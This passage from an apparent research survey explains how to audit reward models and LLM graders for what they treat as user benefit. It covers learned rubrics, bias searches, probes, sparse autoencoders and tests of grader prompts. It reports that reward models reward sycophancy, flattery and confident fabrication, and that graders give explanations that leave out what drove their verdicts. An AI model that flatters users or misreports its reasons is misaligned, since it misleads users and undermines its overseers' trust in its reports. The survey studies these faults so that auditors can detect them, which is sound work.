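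| Doubtful or missing information | Takes the user's premise as valid; may penalize refusing to guess | Prefers a targeted question or a short refusal to an invented answer |
| Tone | Affirms the user's sentiment in warm or confident language | Natural; avoids validation that doesn't fit the context |
| Unrequested help | Welcomes suggestions where appropriate | Penalizes tips that overshadow the request |

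The ordinary users' rubric favors giving users what they asked for and much that pleases them in the moment. If someone asks for a budget based on a misunderstanding of her tax bill, an assistant that produced the budget would score higher than one that questioned the bill. Sodhi and colleagues warn that optimizing for such preferences could amplify flattery and produce confident fabrications that are apparent only on closer inspection. The experts' rubric describes a narrower assistant that is more careful about facts. Neither published rubric has a category for teaching users, discouraging dependence or leaving decisions to them. These qualities may not affect the reward models' scores, or the compared responses may rarely have differed in them.

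On the ordinary users' data, rubrics learned from the reward model's scores reached about 76% accuracy on comparisons held back from training, against about 64% for rubrics learned directly from the users' raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in the labels, which gives the search a cleaner signal. It probably smooths out some real disagreement among users as well. The rubrics learned from its scores still get about one comparison in four wrong, and those errors could easily include a preference that matters only in conversations with distressed people.

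The rubrics also became somewhat harder to interpret as their agreement with the reward model improved. Midway through training, rubrics for the experts' reward model assigned explicit weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for tone, which included avoiding sycophancy. Later rubrics dropped most of the weights and left the grader to balance the criteria. As with extracted principles, an auditor can't tell from these criteria how much accuracy matters relative to tone.

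Sodhi and colleagues state two main limits of ARGO. It learns one rubric for each domain, which is too coarse where different kinds of request call for different standards, so they propose adding criteria that depend on the prompt. They also don't know how reliably a developer could remove an unwanted behaviour by deleting its criterion from the rubric and training a language model with the edited version. The rubric gives an auditor a list of traits to test, but its agreement with the reward model is only a correlation, so the auditor would need counterfactual pairs to confirm each criterion.

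### When the reference has its own idea of user benefit

Claude Sonnet 4.5 works well as the standard for what the reward model should prefer when the trait is triple spaces, and nearly as well when it is invented quotations, since every published specification asks for honesty. It works less well for the trait that had the largest average effect on reward among the ten confirmed biases.

That trait came from prompts in which users ask the assistant to affirm a conspiracy theory. The response adds a sentence suggesting that the user speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. This addition raised the reward by 2.5 to 3.2 points, depending on the rewriter, but the judge preferred the response with the suggestion in only 17% to 26% of pairs. By the researchers' definition, the reward model is therefore biased towards responses that recommend professional help.

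There is a reasonable case for the judge's view. In one pair, a user says his family thinks contrails are just ice crystals, and wants the assistant to confirm that they are a cover for population control. He doesn't mention distress. The suggestion leaves his question unanswered and could sound like a remark about his sanity, so it does poorly on both momentary satisfaction and giving him what he asked for. But the original response was a bare refusal, "I can't help with that." Some people who believe the government is spraying them with chemicals are frightened, and for them the added sentence may be the only useful part of the reply. An auditor who gave priority to longer-term benefit could agree with the reward model's preference on those prompts.

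The constitution published by Anthropic, the judge's developer, rejects automatic referrals on emotional topics. It came out after Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the judge's choices may reflect a similar outlook in its training, or only that the sentence was out of place. The win rates don't distinguish these explanations, and a judge from another company might have chosen differently.

Wang and colleagues offer two answers to this kind of objection. First, they print randomly chosen pairs for five of the biases, including this one, and write that readers can verify that the rewritten responses are worse. This works for triple spaces, but readers will judge the referral by their own idea of what the user needs, which is what is in dispute. Their second, more useful answer is that the method applies to any two models and finds traits that one favors and the other disfavors, "even though one may not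 be strictly better than the other". On this reading, the search shows that Skywork-V2-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagree about when to mention professional help, but not which is right. Wang and colleagues' plain-language summary for the ICML conference makes a stronger claim, describing the faults they look for as answers that are misleading, poorly formatted or "otherwise worse for users".

An auditor could learn more by measuring separately how much the referral raises the score for users who sound frightened and for users who don't. An equal increase would suggest that the reward model rewards referrals indiscriminately. Few people would call it a fault if the score rose only for frightened users.

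The choice of judge as a reference also affects which preferences the search can find. The search discards traits that the judge likes, so it misses any preference that the judge shares with the reward model. Many general-purpose models learned partly from human approval, as reward models do, so both could favor gentle flattery. The search can also exclude traits on which the judge is neutral. When users asked for opinions on politicians, adding a sentence on what would change the assistant's view raised the reward by 1.7 to 3.1 points. Such a sentence could help users weigh the opinion and argue with it, which is close to supporting their control over their own lives. The judge neither clearly liked nor disliked it, so it did not count as a bias. Anyone studying the reward model's conception of user benefit, as opposed to its mistakes, should keep every trait with a large effect on reward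 and report the judge's opinion beside it.

Other reference standards also have gaps. Fein and colleagues tested the same Skywork model on maths, reasoning and knowledge questions with known answers, which need no judge, but there is no answer key for whether to reassure someone. He and colleagues treat disagreement with human labels as a sign of bias, which misses any fault the labellers share, such as a preference for being agreed with. The experts' reward model in OpenAI's study comes closest to a developer's own standard, since its labellers knew the company's policies. If that model replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, the evolutionary search would look for traits that ordinary users' preferences reward but the experts' preferences do not. The experts' labels would still reflect a particular idea of user benefit, but one closer to what the developer has committed to follow.

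## Looking inside a reward model

The searches in the previous section could only find preferences for traits that some sampled response had. For very short replies, an auditor can score every possible answer instead of sampling. For longer ones, an auditor who has the reward model's weights can examine the intermediate numbers it computes before producing a score.

### Scoring every possible one-word reply

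Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 256,000 replies for the models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. The method uses only scores, so it would also work on a reward model with private weights if the developer allowed enough queries.

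One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and scored "wonder" and "hope" nearly as high. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also rated "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring replies included slurs, words for violence, and terms for Black people. The Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of computer code but also included terms for gay people. Christian and colleagues suspect that terms for these groups appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of the training data.

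Asking for the worst thing ever did not simply reverse the ranking, since non-committal replies such as "depends" scored well on both questions. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, and in some models this remained true after controlling for how positive the words were.

The same researchers compared the reward models' rankings with one from a website where volunteers choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. On more than 7,000 items, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.55 with one another and 0.29 with the volunteers' ranking. The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while the models placed it about 320th on average. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th, and the models about 6,600th. The volunteers are not a representative group and saw a picture with each item, so part of the disagreement may come from how the comparison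 was set up.

Few users want a one-word answer, and a word's rank may be weak evidence of how a reward model scores a paragraph of advice. Christian and colleagues searched for longer replies that one of the models scored highly and found similar patterns, but many of the highest-scoring replies were ungrammatical text that an assistant would be unlikely to write.

### Values inherited from the base model

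Psychologists group many human values under two headings. Agency concerns achieving one's own goals, and includes words such as "success", "skills" and "freedom". Communion concerns forming and keeping relationships, and includes "love", "family" and "friendship". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) took 263 words that human experts had sorted under the two headings and had the same ten reward models rank them as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for something good and half for something bad.

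On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Both groups had more communion words than agency words on average among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with 3.67 communion and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models and 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

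The split already existed in the base models, meaning the language models from which developers had built the reward models. In small versions of Gemma and Llama, the probabilities of the words as replies showed the same pattern, even before any training to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues also turned the difference between two language models into a score for each token:

score = ½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p),

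where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The factor ½ (p + q) stops tokens that neither model would ever write from dominating the ranking. For the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models. A developer could run this comparison before choosing a base model for its reward model.

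To test whether preference data removes the difference, the researchers trained reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early, then stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training. When they varied the amount of data, mitigating the gap seemed to take about 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

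Given these results, a reward model probably extrapolates partly from its base model on traits that the preference data cannot measure, such as encouraging reliance on the assistant. Two developers could hire the same labellers, follow the same specification and still reward different kinds of help because their base models differ. In the sister example, one reward model might favour a reply that urges reconciliation, and the other a reply that helps the user get what she wants. Christian and colleagues did not test responses like these. Agency in their sense also differs from control over one's own life, since a reply can praise success and ambition while making the user's decision for her. But the finding is reason enough to repeat an audit whenever a developer changes the base model, even if the preference data stay the same.

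Another approach measures opinions instead of single words. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined reward models' attitudes on controversial topics and found that they matched several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompts meant to steer the scores towards a target group's preferences were not enough to overcome this. Developers therefore can't rely on describing the user in the prompt to make a reward model adopt that user's idea of a good answer.

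### Linear probes

When a reward model reads a prompt and response, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers called an activation. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries. The score usually comes from the last layer's activation at the last token, h, through a weighted sum:

score = w · h + b.

Here w is a list of fitted weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

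A linear probe is a direction among these numbers that tracks a trait. Fein and colleagues build one by averaging the activations of responses that have the trait, subtracting the average for responses that lack it, and scaling the result to length 1. If p is the probe, then p · h measures how strongly a response shows the trait. To remove the direction, they replace h with

h − α (p · h) p,

where α sets the strength of the removal and is normally 1. The score then changes by −α (p · h)(w · p). If w · p is zero, a probe can detect the trait perfectly while the score ignores it.

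Fein and colleagues tested the method on five reward models. For length, they built the probe from concise and padded correct answers to maths problems. Removing the direction reduced the bias both in the older model that rewarded padding and in the newer ones that penalized it. They also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to general instructions, using a probe fitted to separate prompts of the same kind. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

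The probe for uncertainty was built from pairs of answers that were identical except that one began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". At first, all five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with the hedge. After the direction found by the probe was removed, each model preferred the direct version on questions where it had originally picked the right answer, and the hedged version where it had picked a wrong one. Someone about to act on a wrong answer is better off with the hedge, so this edit moved the scores towards longer-term goods.

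Removal also reduced a preference for answers in certain list positions, in only three models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to no lower than 69.3%.

The strength of the edit can matter a lot. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well a reward model's preferred label tracked the model's accuracy. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. In the second model, the directions seem to have carried information about whether the answer was right.

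Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or accepting other drawbacks. They put the preference for particular language models' writing styles in the same class of bias, which they consider too entangled with other signals for a single direction to isolate. The method worked mostly on biases about form, but agreement with the user is the bias most relevant to the dispute over user benefit.

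### Sparse autoencoders on activations

To use a probe, the auditor must choose the trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder can instead split a reward model's activations into thousands of candidate features. Movva and colleagues applied one to text embeddings, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called SARM that builds one into the reward model itself.

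1. Collect activations. They ran 50 million passages of web text through a Llama 3 model and kept the middle layer's activation at the last token of each sentence, because that token tends to carry information about the whole sentence.
2. Train the autoencoder. It converts each activation into a much longer list of feature values, keeps only the largest few, sets the rest to zero, and learns to rebuild the original activation from them. For the 8-billion-parameter model this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.
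3. Build the reward model. The researchers discarded the layers above the middle one and attached the autoencoder's encoder, frozen, with one adjustable weight per feature. They then trained these weights and the lower layers on preference data with the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Name the features. They ran the finished reward model on other preference data, collected the texts on which each feature was active, and asked GPT-4o to describe what the texts had in common.
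5. Trace a score. The score is the sum of each feature's value z times its weight w, so anyone can list the active features and what each contributed. A feature with a value of 50 and a weight of 0.0008 adds 0.04.
6. Edit a weight. The researchers picked the feature most associated with safe responses, multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored a benchmark. Scores rose for the better responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else.

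The sum in step 5 is exact, which makes SARM the clearest of these methods, but its feature names are less reliable. GPT-4o described feature 60427 as concerning communication, privacy and ethics, and found no clear deviations from those themes. But one of the three texts printed for it reads "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Because the feature has a positive weight, it may partly reward invitations to keep talking. An auditor concerned about dependence could miss this by relying on the label "Ethical considerations".

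The edit in step 6 also doesn't prove that the feature's name is right. Multiplying a feature's weight always changes the score wherever the feature is active, so the experiment shows only that the feature is active mainly on safe responses. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, above larger models in the comparison, but because it is a new reward model, it can't be used to explain the scores of the reward model a developer already uses.

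Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, start from a finished reward model, which they had trained on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They fitted a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to activations three-quarters of the way through its layers. For each feature, they added up its activity at the ends of sentences, separately for chosen and rejected responses, and calculated

s = (chosen − rejected) / (chosen + rejected + C),

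where C is the average of chosen + rejected over all features, and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. If a feature totals 600 on chosen responses and 200 on rejected ones, and C is 200, then s is 0.4. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative s for relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept 32 features rated 5.

The top feature again shows how hard it is to name features. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its s is positive (0.59), which means it was more active in the chosen responses, and those should be the safer ones. Perhaps refusals activate it because they mention the harm they decline to help with.

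To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to rank the preference pairs by how strongly each one taught safety. They then reversed the labels of a small share of the highest-ranked pairs and trained new reward models. Accuracy dropped substantially on safety questions but barely changed on chat. Discarding the lowest-ranked pairs improved safety. A developer who wants to repair its data can therefore use the features to find the training pairs that matter. The test doesn't show that the original reward model used those features to compute its scores, because the researchers never changed a feature inside it.

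### Looking for a "validates the user" direction

An auditor could combine these methods to ask whether a reward model's score depends on an internal signal for validating the user.

She would begin with counterfactual pairs of replies to a user's plan, where only one reply affirms the user's judgment. Half the plans should be sound and half seriously flawed. She would fit a difference-of-means probe to pairs about work and money, then check whether it also separates pairs about family and health. Success would show only that the signal is present. Language models learn to predict all kinds of text, including compliments, so many reward models probably represent whether a reply is flattering even if this doesn't affect their scores.

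To test whether the score depends on the direction, she removes the direction and scores the replies again. She needs new pairs for this, preferably from a different rewriter, because the pairs she used to fit the probe can't provide evidence. The probe is the average difference within those pairs, so fully removing the direction at the last layer makes their average score gap exactly zero, whatever they differ in.

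Suppose the validating reply scores 0.9 higher on average in new pairs, removing the direction cuts that lead to 0.3, and removing random directions leaves it near 0.9. That would be good evidence that most of the preference depends on the direction she found. She should also fit a probe for friendly tone, using pairs that differ only in friendliness. If removing that probe's direction also cuts the lead to 0.3, she may have found a preference for warmth rather than validation. Adding the validation direction to the activations of neutral replies should raise their scores, and the reward model's accuracy on unrelated questions should stay about the same.

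If the lead remains at 0.9, the score may depend on something else that validating replies share, or the model may encode validation in several directions. She could check for more directions by removing the first, fitting a second and repeating the test. Fein and colleagues found that smaller or differently trained reward models can spread one bias over more than one direction.

The flawed plans matter most. A reward model that favors momentary satisfaction should score validation higher for good and bad plans alike, while one that favors longer-term goods should do so only when the plan deserves it. The failure with agreement suggests that removing the direction might reduce deserved and undeserved encouragement together. She would then have located part of the preference without finding a way to repair it.

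### How far to trust the features

A sparse autoencoder may find only what a much simpler method would also find. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on a language model's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning. A selected group of its features separated the two classes cleanly. But a classifier using only the frequencies of words and phrases separated them with an AUC of 0.75 on held-out text, and three surface features (length, a finished reasoning block and a boxed final answer) reached 0.70. The high-reward texts were more often complete: 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward texts. The study is small, with single runs, and its rewards came from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but its controls are easy to copy. If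 word counts identify validating replies as well as a "validation" feature does, the feature's accuracy is not evidence that the reward model has a concept of validation.

Feature lists can also depend on chance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders repeatedly on the same language models from different random starting points. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in another, which was worse than for 50 features picked at random. They traced this to a few extremely large activation values, which put 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers along a single direction. Each run rebuilds that direction from different features, which then dominate the ranking by importance. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top-50 features that recurred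 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

SARM uses the same type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama models. It may avoid most of this problem, because the extreme values in Llama occur mostly at the first token and SARM uses the ends of sentences. SAFER's autoencoder is first trained on every token, so it seems more likely to be affected. Even with the correction, only 44% to 68% of all features recur between runs. An auditor who plans to report a feature should train the autoencoder at least twice and check that the feature appears every time.

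The most general objection is to choosing features by correlation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observing which features accompany a behaviour is not, in general, enough to predict the effect of changing them. Ordinary text shows how a model responds to naturally occurring activations, but an edit can produce activations that never occur naturally. In one example, a language model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature a standard method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

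Across four language models, predictions based on correlation got the direction of the change right in only 17% to 35% of single-feature removals. Predictions based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation, got it right in 91% to 97%. Computing gradients takes one backward pass per prompt. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Delisle and Tan studied reward models, but gradients are easy to apply to them because a reward model's output is a single score.

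SAFER is vulnerable to this objection because it selects features by how their activity differs between chosen and rejected responses. SARM's scores are less vulnerable because its last step is a sum, so each feature's contribution is known exactly. Its feature names are still based on correlation. To test a name, an auditor can write pairs of responses that differ only in the named trait, then check whether the feature's value changes and how much of the score difference that change accounts for. For feature 60427, she could add the closing invitation to one reply and a sentence about privacy to another, and see which raises the feature's value more.

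## Auditing a language model that grades from a written prompt

Reading an AI grader's prompt doesn't show how the model will interpret it. Suppose the prompt asks which response better "serves the user's long-term interests". In the sister example, one model might take the phrase to favour the reply with an explanation, another the advice to talk to her sister, and a third the reply alone, on the assumption that the user knows her own interests. Clifford and colleagues found that models often disagree about which response a principle favours, even when the principle is simpler.

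An audit has to cover the grader prompt together with the model that reads it, the model's settings (such as temperature, which controls how random the output is), and the rule that combines verdicts into the number used in training. A change to any of these can change which responses score well.

### What two published texts settle

Developers rarely publish the grader prompts they train with, so complete examples have to come from research. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) includes the grader prompts used to score 11 small language models during reinforcement learning. The grader, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had to predict how a simulated user would rate the chatbot's latest reply from 1 to 10. The prompt states what the user wants, for example that he "would like to drink and is looking for a reason to justify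 it". On the therapy and advice tasks, it adds that the user hates replies that "refuse to engage with them" or "feel scripted".

This prompt equates user benefit with momentary satisfaction, a standard the researchers chose to study the harm it can cause. It also requires low scores for refusals. The model still has to judge whether a warning counts as refusing to engage, whether advice to see a therapist feels scripted, and how much tone matters compared with agreement.

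To see how the model had filled these gaps, Eshuijs and colleagues fitted a regression to 15,636 replies to users who wanted encouragement for harmful plans or for their political views:

reward = a + b × harm + c₁ × feature₁ + … + cₙ × featureₙ + error.

Here "harm" is another grader's rating of how much the reply encouraged the harmful behaviour or, on political questions, took the user's side. The features are countable properties of the text, such as its length or the number of questions it contains.

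Plain refusals and caution phrases such as "before making" lowered the reward on all three tasks (therapy, advice and politics). On therapy and advice, referring the user to a professional lowered the reward, while asking the user questions raised it. The prompts contain no instruction about caution or referrals. The grader apparently inferred that a user looking for encouragement would dislike both, so an auditor who searched the prompt for a clause against referrals would have missed the penalty.

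The harm rating alone explained 65% of the variation in reward on politics, 29% on advice and only 5% on therapy. Adding the text features raised these figures to 70%, 48% and 24%. The researchers caution that the coefficients describe only what the grader rewarded among the replies their models wrote, not how it would weigh features across all possible replies. The link between harm and reward may be weak on therapy only because the models wrote few harmful replies there.

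The choice of features also limits the result. The researchers picked them after reading replies whose reward the harm rating failed to explain, so they chose and tested the features in the same experiment. A feature also may not measure what its name implies. Words such as "however" raised the reward on political questions, but many of the replies mentioned the opposing view only to argue that the user was right, so the higher reward doesn't necessarily reflect a preference for balance.

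A rubric can leave less for the grading model to decide. In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of healthcare conversations, clinicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and the grader decides only whether a reply meets each criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the format with a patient whose blood pressure stays high despite treatment. The criterion requires the reply to name a standard second-line class of drug and a correct starting dose. The rubric therefore determines that a specific drug and dose would benefit this patient, but the model still decides what counts as standard and correct. A reply earns no credit for leaving the choice to the patient unless a criterion mentions it.

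### Changing one part at a time

The procedure below changes one part of the grader at a time and checks whether the verdicts change with it.

| Step | What it isolates | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the version | The auditor's own changes, as opposed to the developer's | Results differ a month later and nobody can tell why |
| Repeat identical runs | The grader's randomness | Verdicts change although nothing else did |
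| Swap the order of the responses | Position, as opposed to content | The verdict stays with first or second place |
| Reword the prompt | Wording, as opposed to meaning | Verdicts change more often than on identical runs |
| Delete one clause at a time | What each clause contributes | Removing an important clause changes nothing |
| Swap the model | The model's reading of the text | The same prompt rewards different traits |
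| Rerun the pair tests | Whether a preference for a trait survives the other changes | The win rate depends on something that should not matter |

Fixing the grader's version means recording the model's dated release, the exact prompt, the settings and how a program extracts the verdict. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) discarded a pilot because one wrong setting made a grader so inconsistent with itself that the effect they were studying disappeared.

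Repeat runs give a baseline for the rewording test. Bellibatlu and colleagues measure

cost of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two runs of one wording.

Rewording a grader's prompt can change more of its verdicts than rerunning the same prompt does. When Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it gave the same rating on 99.8% of repeat runs but only 79.2% after rewording, a loss of about 21 percentage points. Among graders that agreed with themselves on at least 90% of repeat runs, the average loss was 18 points for coherence (16 if all 25 graders are counted), 6 for judging whether a statement was true, and 3 to 5 for choosing between two passages or responses. Only the losses for coherence and truth clearly exceeded the researchers' 2-point threshold once they allowed for similarities between models from the same company. Judging someone's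 long-term interests is probably at least as open-ended as judging coherence, so an auditor should expect wording to matter there too.

The test assumes that the two wordings mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked that both asked for the same kind of answer, but had no independent judge confirm that the meaning matched. This is a bigger problem for user benefit, since "long-term interests" and "lasting well-being" are not quite synonyms. Because rewording can change the meaning, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) limits its stability test to typos, line breaks and synonyms, and treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument. An auditor can use small edits to test the grader's stability and fuller rewordings to test the developer's specification. If the developer would accept two rewordings as faithful to the specification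 but they favour different replies, the specification does not determine which reply training rewards.

The order in which a grader sees two replies can affect its choice as much as the preference under test. Suppose an auditor compares a reply alone with the same reply plus an explanation, and the explained version wins 70% of pairs when it comes second and 40% when it comes first. Its average win rate over the two orders is 55%, but an auditor who always put it second would report 70%. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the two smallest models tested chose the second response about 80% of the time when comparing single qualities, whichever response that was. The order of the criteria can also matter. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reworded the criteria in its rubrics and reversed their order, and found that scores shifted more for methods that relied directly on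 the rubric's text.

Deleting clauses from a grading prompt one at a time shows which instructions affect the grades. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies this method to a grader that checks whether AI agents completed tasks such as changing an airline booking. Of five criteria, only the one on fulfilling the request clearly mattered. Without it, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 75.8%, and the rate at which the grader passed unsuccessful work rose from 11.5% to 13.5%.

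Deleting a clause may leave the verdicts unchanged even when the grader follows it, because the model may grade that way without being told or another clause may cover the same ground. In the second case, the auditor should delete both clauses together. Reversing the clause is a stronger test. Bagaria and colleagues reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while keeping the reply the same, so the verdict should always have flipped. It flipped for 16.8% of replies written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. When they kept the criterion and compared a reply written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed as expected in 37.7% of 493 pairs. Faulty reversals may explain some of the failures, since a small model wrote the reversed material. The grader was also a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a stronger one might do much better. Still, including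 a criterion in a rubric does not show that the grader applies it.

Rerunning the prompt with a different model tests how much the grades depend on the model. Eshuijs and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat the scoring of 3,300 replies. Its predictions of user satisfaction fell within one point of the original grader's for only 12% of replies, and the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones) was 0.44. Ratings of harm agreed within one point for 82% of replies, with a tau of 0.75. The harm prompt asked a more concrete question, which may explain the difference, but the comparison is imperfect because the original harm ratings came from GPT-4.1 mini, not the model that originally graded satisfaction.

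A panel of graders depends less on any one model than a single grader does. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies adjudication practices from wargaming to AI grading. In its tests, replacing the model behind a single grader changed 7.9% of outcomes, and removing one member of a panel of four changed 3.8%. According to the paper, these tests are not equal, because removing one grader in four is a smaller change than replacing the only one. A panel also does not protect against a preference that all its members share.

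The scoring method can hide or reveal a grader's preference between responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated responses to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scored of four responses achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved, judged by the dataset's reference labels. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two responses directly instead of rating them cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised this share from 21% to 61%.

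An audit of user benefit should run its pair tests in the same format as training. In direct comparisons, a grader might favour praise in most pairs. But if the developer uses 0-to-100 ratings, the same grader might give both replies 85, leaving best-of-N to pick between them at random. The auditor would then report a preference that has no effect on which reply is picked. An auditor who tests ratings when the developer trains on comparisons could make the opposite mistake and miss a preference that influences training.

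The last step combines these tests. In this invented example, a grader prompt includes the clause about long-term interests, and the auditor has 200 pairs of replies, identical except that one in each pair includes an explanation. She shows the grader each pair in both orders.

| Version of the grader | Win rate of the explanation |
|---|---|
| Original | 70% |
| Original, run again | 69% |
| Prompt reworded | 67% |
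| Long-term clause deleted | 68% |
| Long-term clause reversed | 66% |
| Original prompt, different model | 44% |

Only the change of model had a large effect, and the small differences between the first five rows could easily be chance. The preference for explanations probably comes from the first model's own training, although anyone reading the prompt would attribute it to the clause. Upgrading the grader later could reverse what training rewards, even if the prompt stayed the same.

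### Separating what a grader notices from how it weighs it

Two models may disagree about a pair of responses because they detect different qualities in them, or because they detect the same qualities but weigh them differently. *JudgeProfile*, published in September 2026, separates these two causes, which Cao and colleagues call perception and prioritization. They gave 21 language models 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources. For each pair, each model chose an overall winner and, in separate questions, chose which response showed more of each of 87 attributes, such as warmth, specificity and factual accuracy. The models answered each attribute question twice, with the order of the responses swapped, for a total of 182.7 million calls.

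For each attribute k, the reading d_k is 1 if the model found more of it in response A in both orders, −1 if it found more in B in both orders, and 0 otherwise. A logistic model then predicts the grader's overall choice:

P(grader prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)).

The constant b captures any general lean towards A, and each weight w_k estimates how much attribute k counts. Suppose b is zero and two graders agree that reply A is warmer and reply B more specific. The first grader has weights of 0.9 for warmth and 0.4 for specificity, so the sum is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and it has a 62% chance of preferring A. The second has weights of 0.3 and 1.1, so the sum is 0.3 − 1.1 = −0.8 and the chance is 31%.

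Graders that disagreed about the winner still agreed on 85.9% of comparable attribute readings. They differed more in how they weighted the attributes. Weights fitted to two halves of one grader's choices were very similar (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99), while the weights of different graders had an average correlation of 0.61. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. When two graders had both clearly read at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners in 14.5% of comparisons.

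The measured agreement on attributes includes only readings that stayed the same in both orders for both graders. When the graders chose different winners, about 22% of the possible comparisons met this condition. With a single reading of each attribute, graders agreed on attributes no more often than on winners (76.5% versus 76.7%). Agreement was much lower on some attributes that matter a lot to users. For example, when graders disagreed about the winner, they agreed on factual accuracy 64% of the time. Differences in perception therefore remain a plausible cause of many disagreements.

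Cao and colleagues also tested whether a rubric controls how much weight a grader gives each attribute. They named six important attributes in a grader prompt and compared the result with refitting the weights of the same six directly. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric raised agreement with reference labels from 63.8% to 66.8%, while refitting reached 68.6%. But the rubric also moved the grader's attribute weights further from those that best fitted the labels. Adding "respect the user's autonomy" to a rubric could similarly improve a grader's average agreement with labellers without making it give autonomy more weight.

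The logistic model adds up the attributes, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that graders may weigh an attribute differently depending on the query, or rely on interactions between attributes. This limitation is serious for user benefit because a grader might reward encouragement when the user's plan is sound and penalize it when the plan is dangerous. The two effects could cancel out, leaving a weight near zero, as if the grader were indifferent to encouragement. An auditor could fit the model separately to sound and flawed plans, or add a term that multiplies encouragement by whether the plan is flawed. She would also need new attributes, because none of the 87 covers leaving a decision to the user or encouraging reliance on the assistant.

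### Whether to believe a grader's reasons

Many grader prompts ask for an explanation along with the verdict, but the explanation can leave out things that influenced the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested for this by adding labels that stated who wrote each response or when. Graders favoured responses labelled as new (2025) over those labelled as old (1950). They ranked responses labelled as an expert's highest, then a human's, then a language model's, and those labelled as of unknown origin lowest. Their explanations never mentioned the labels and instead cited clarity, fluency or completeness.

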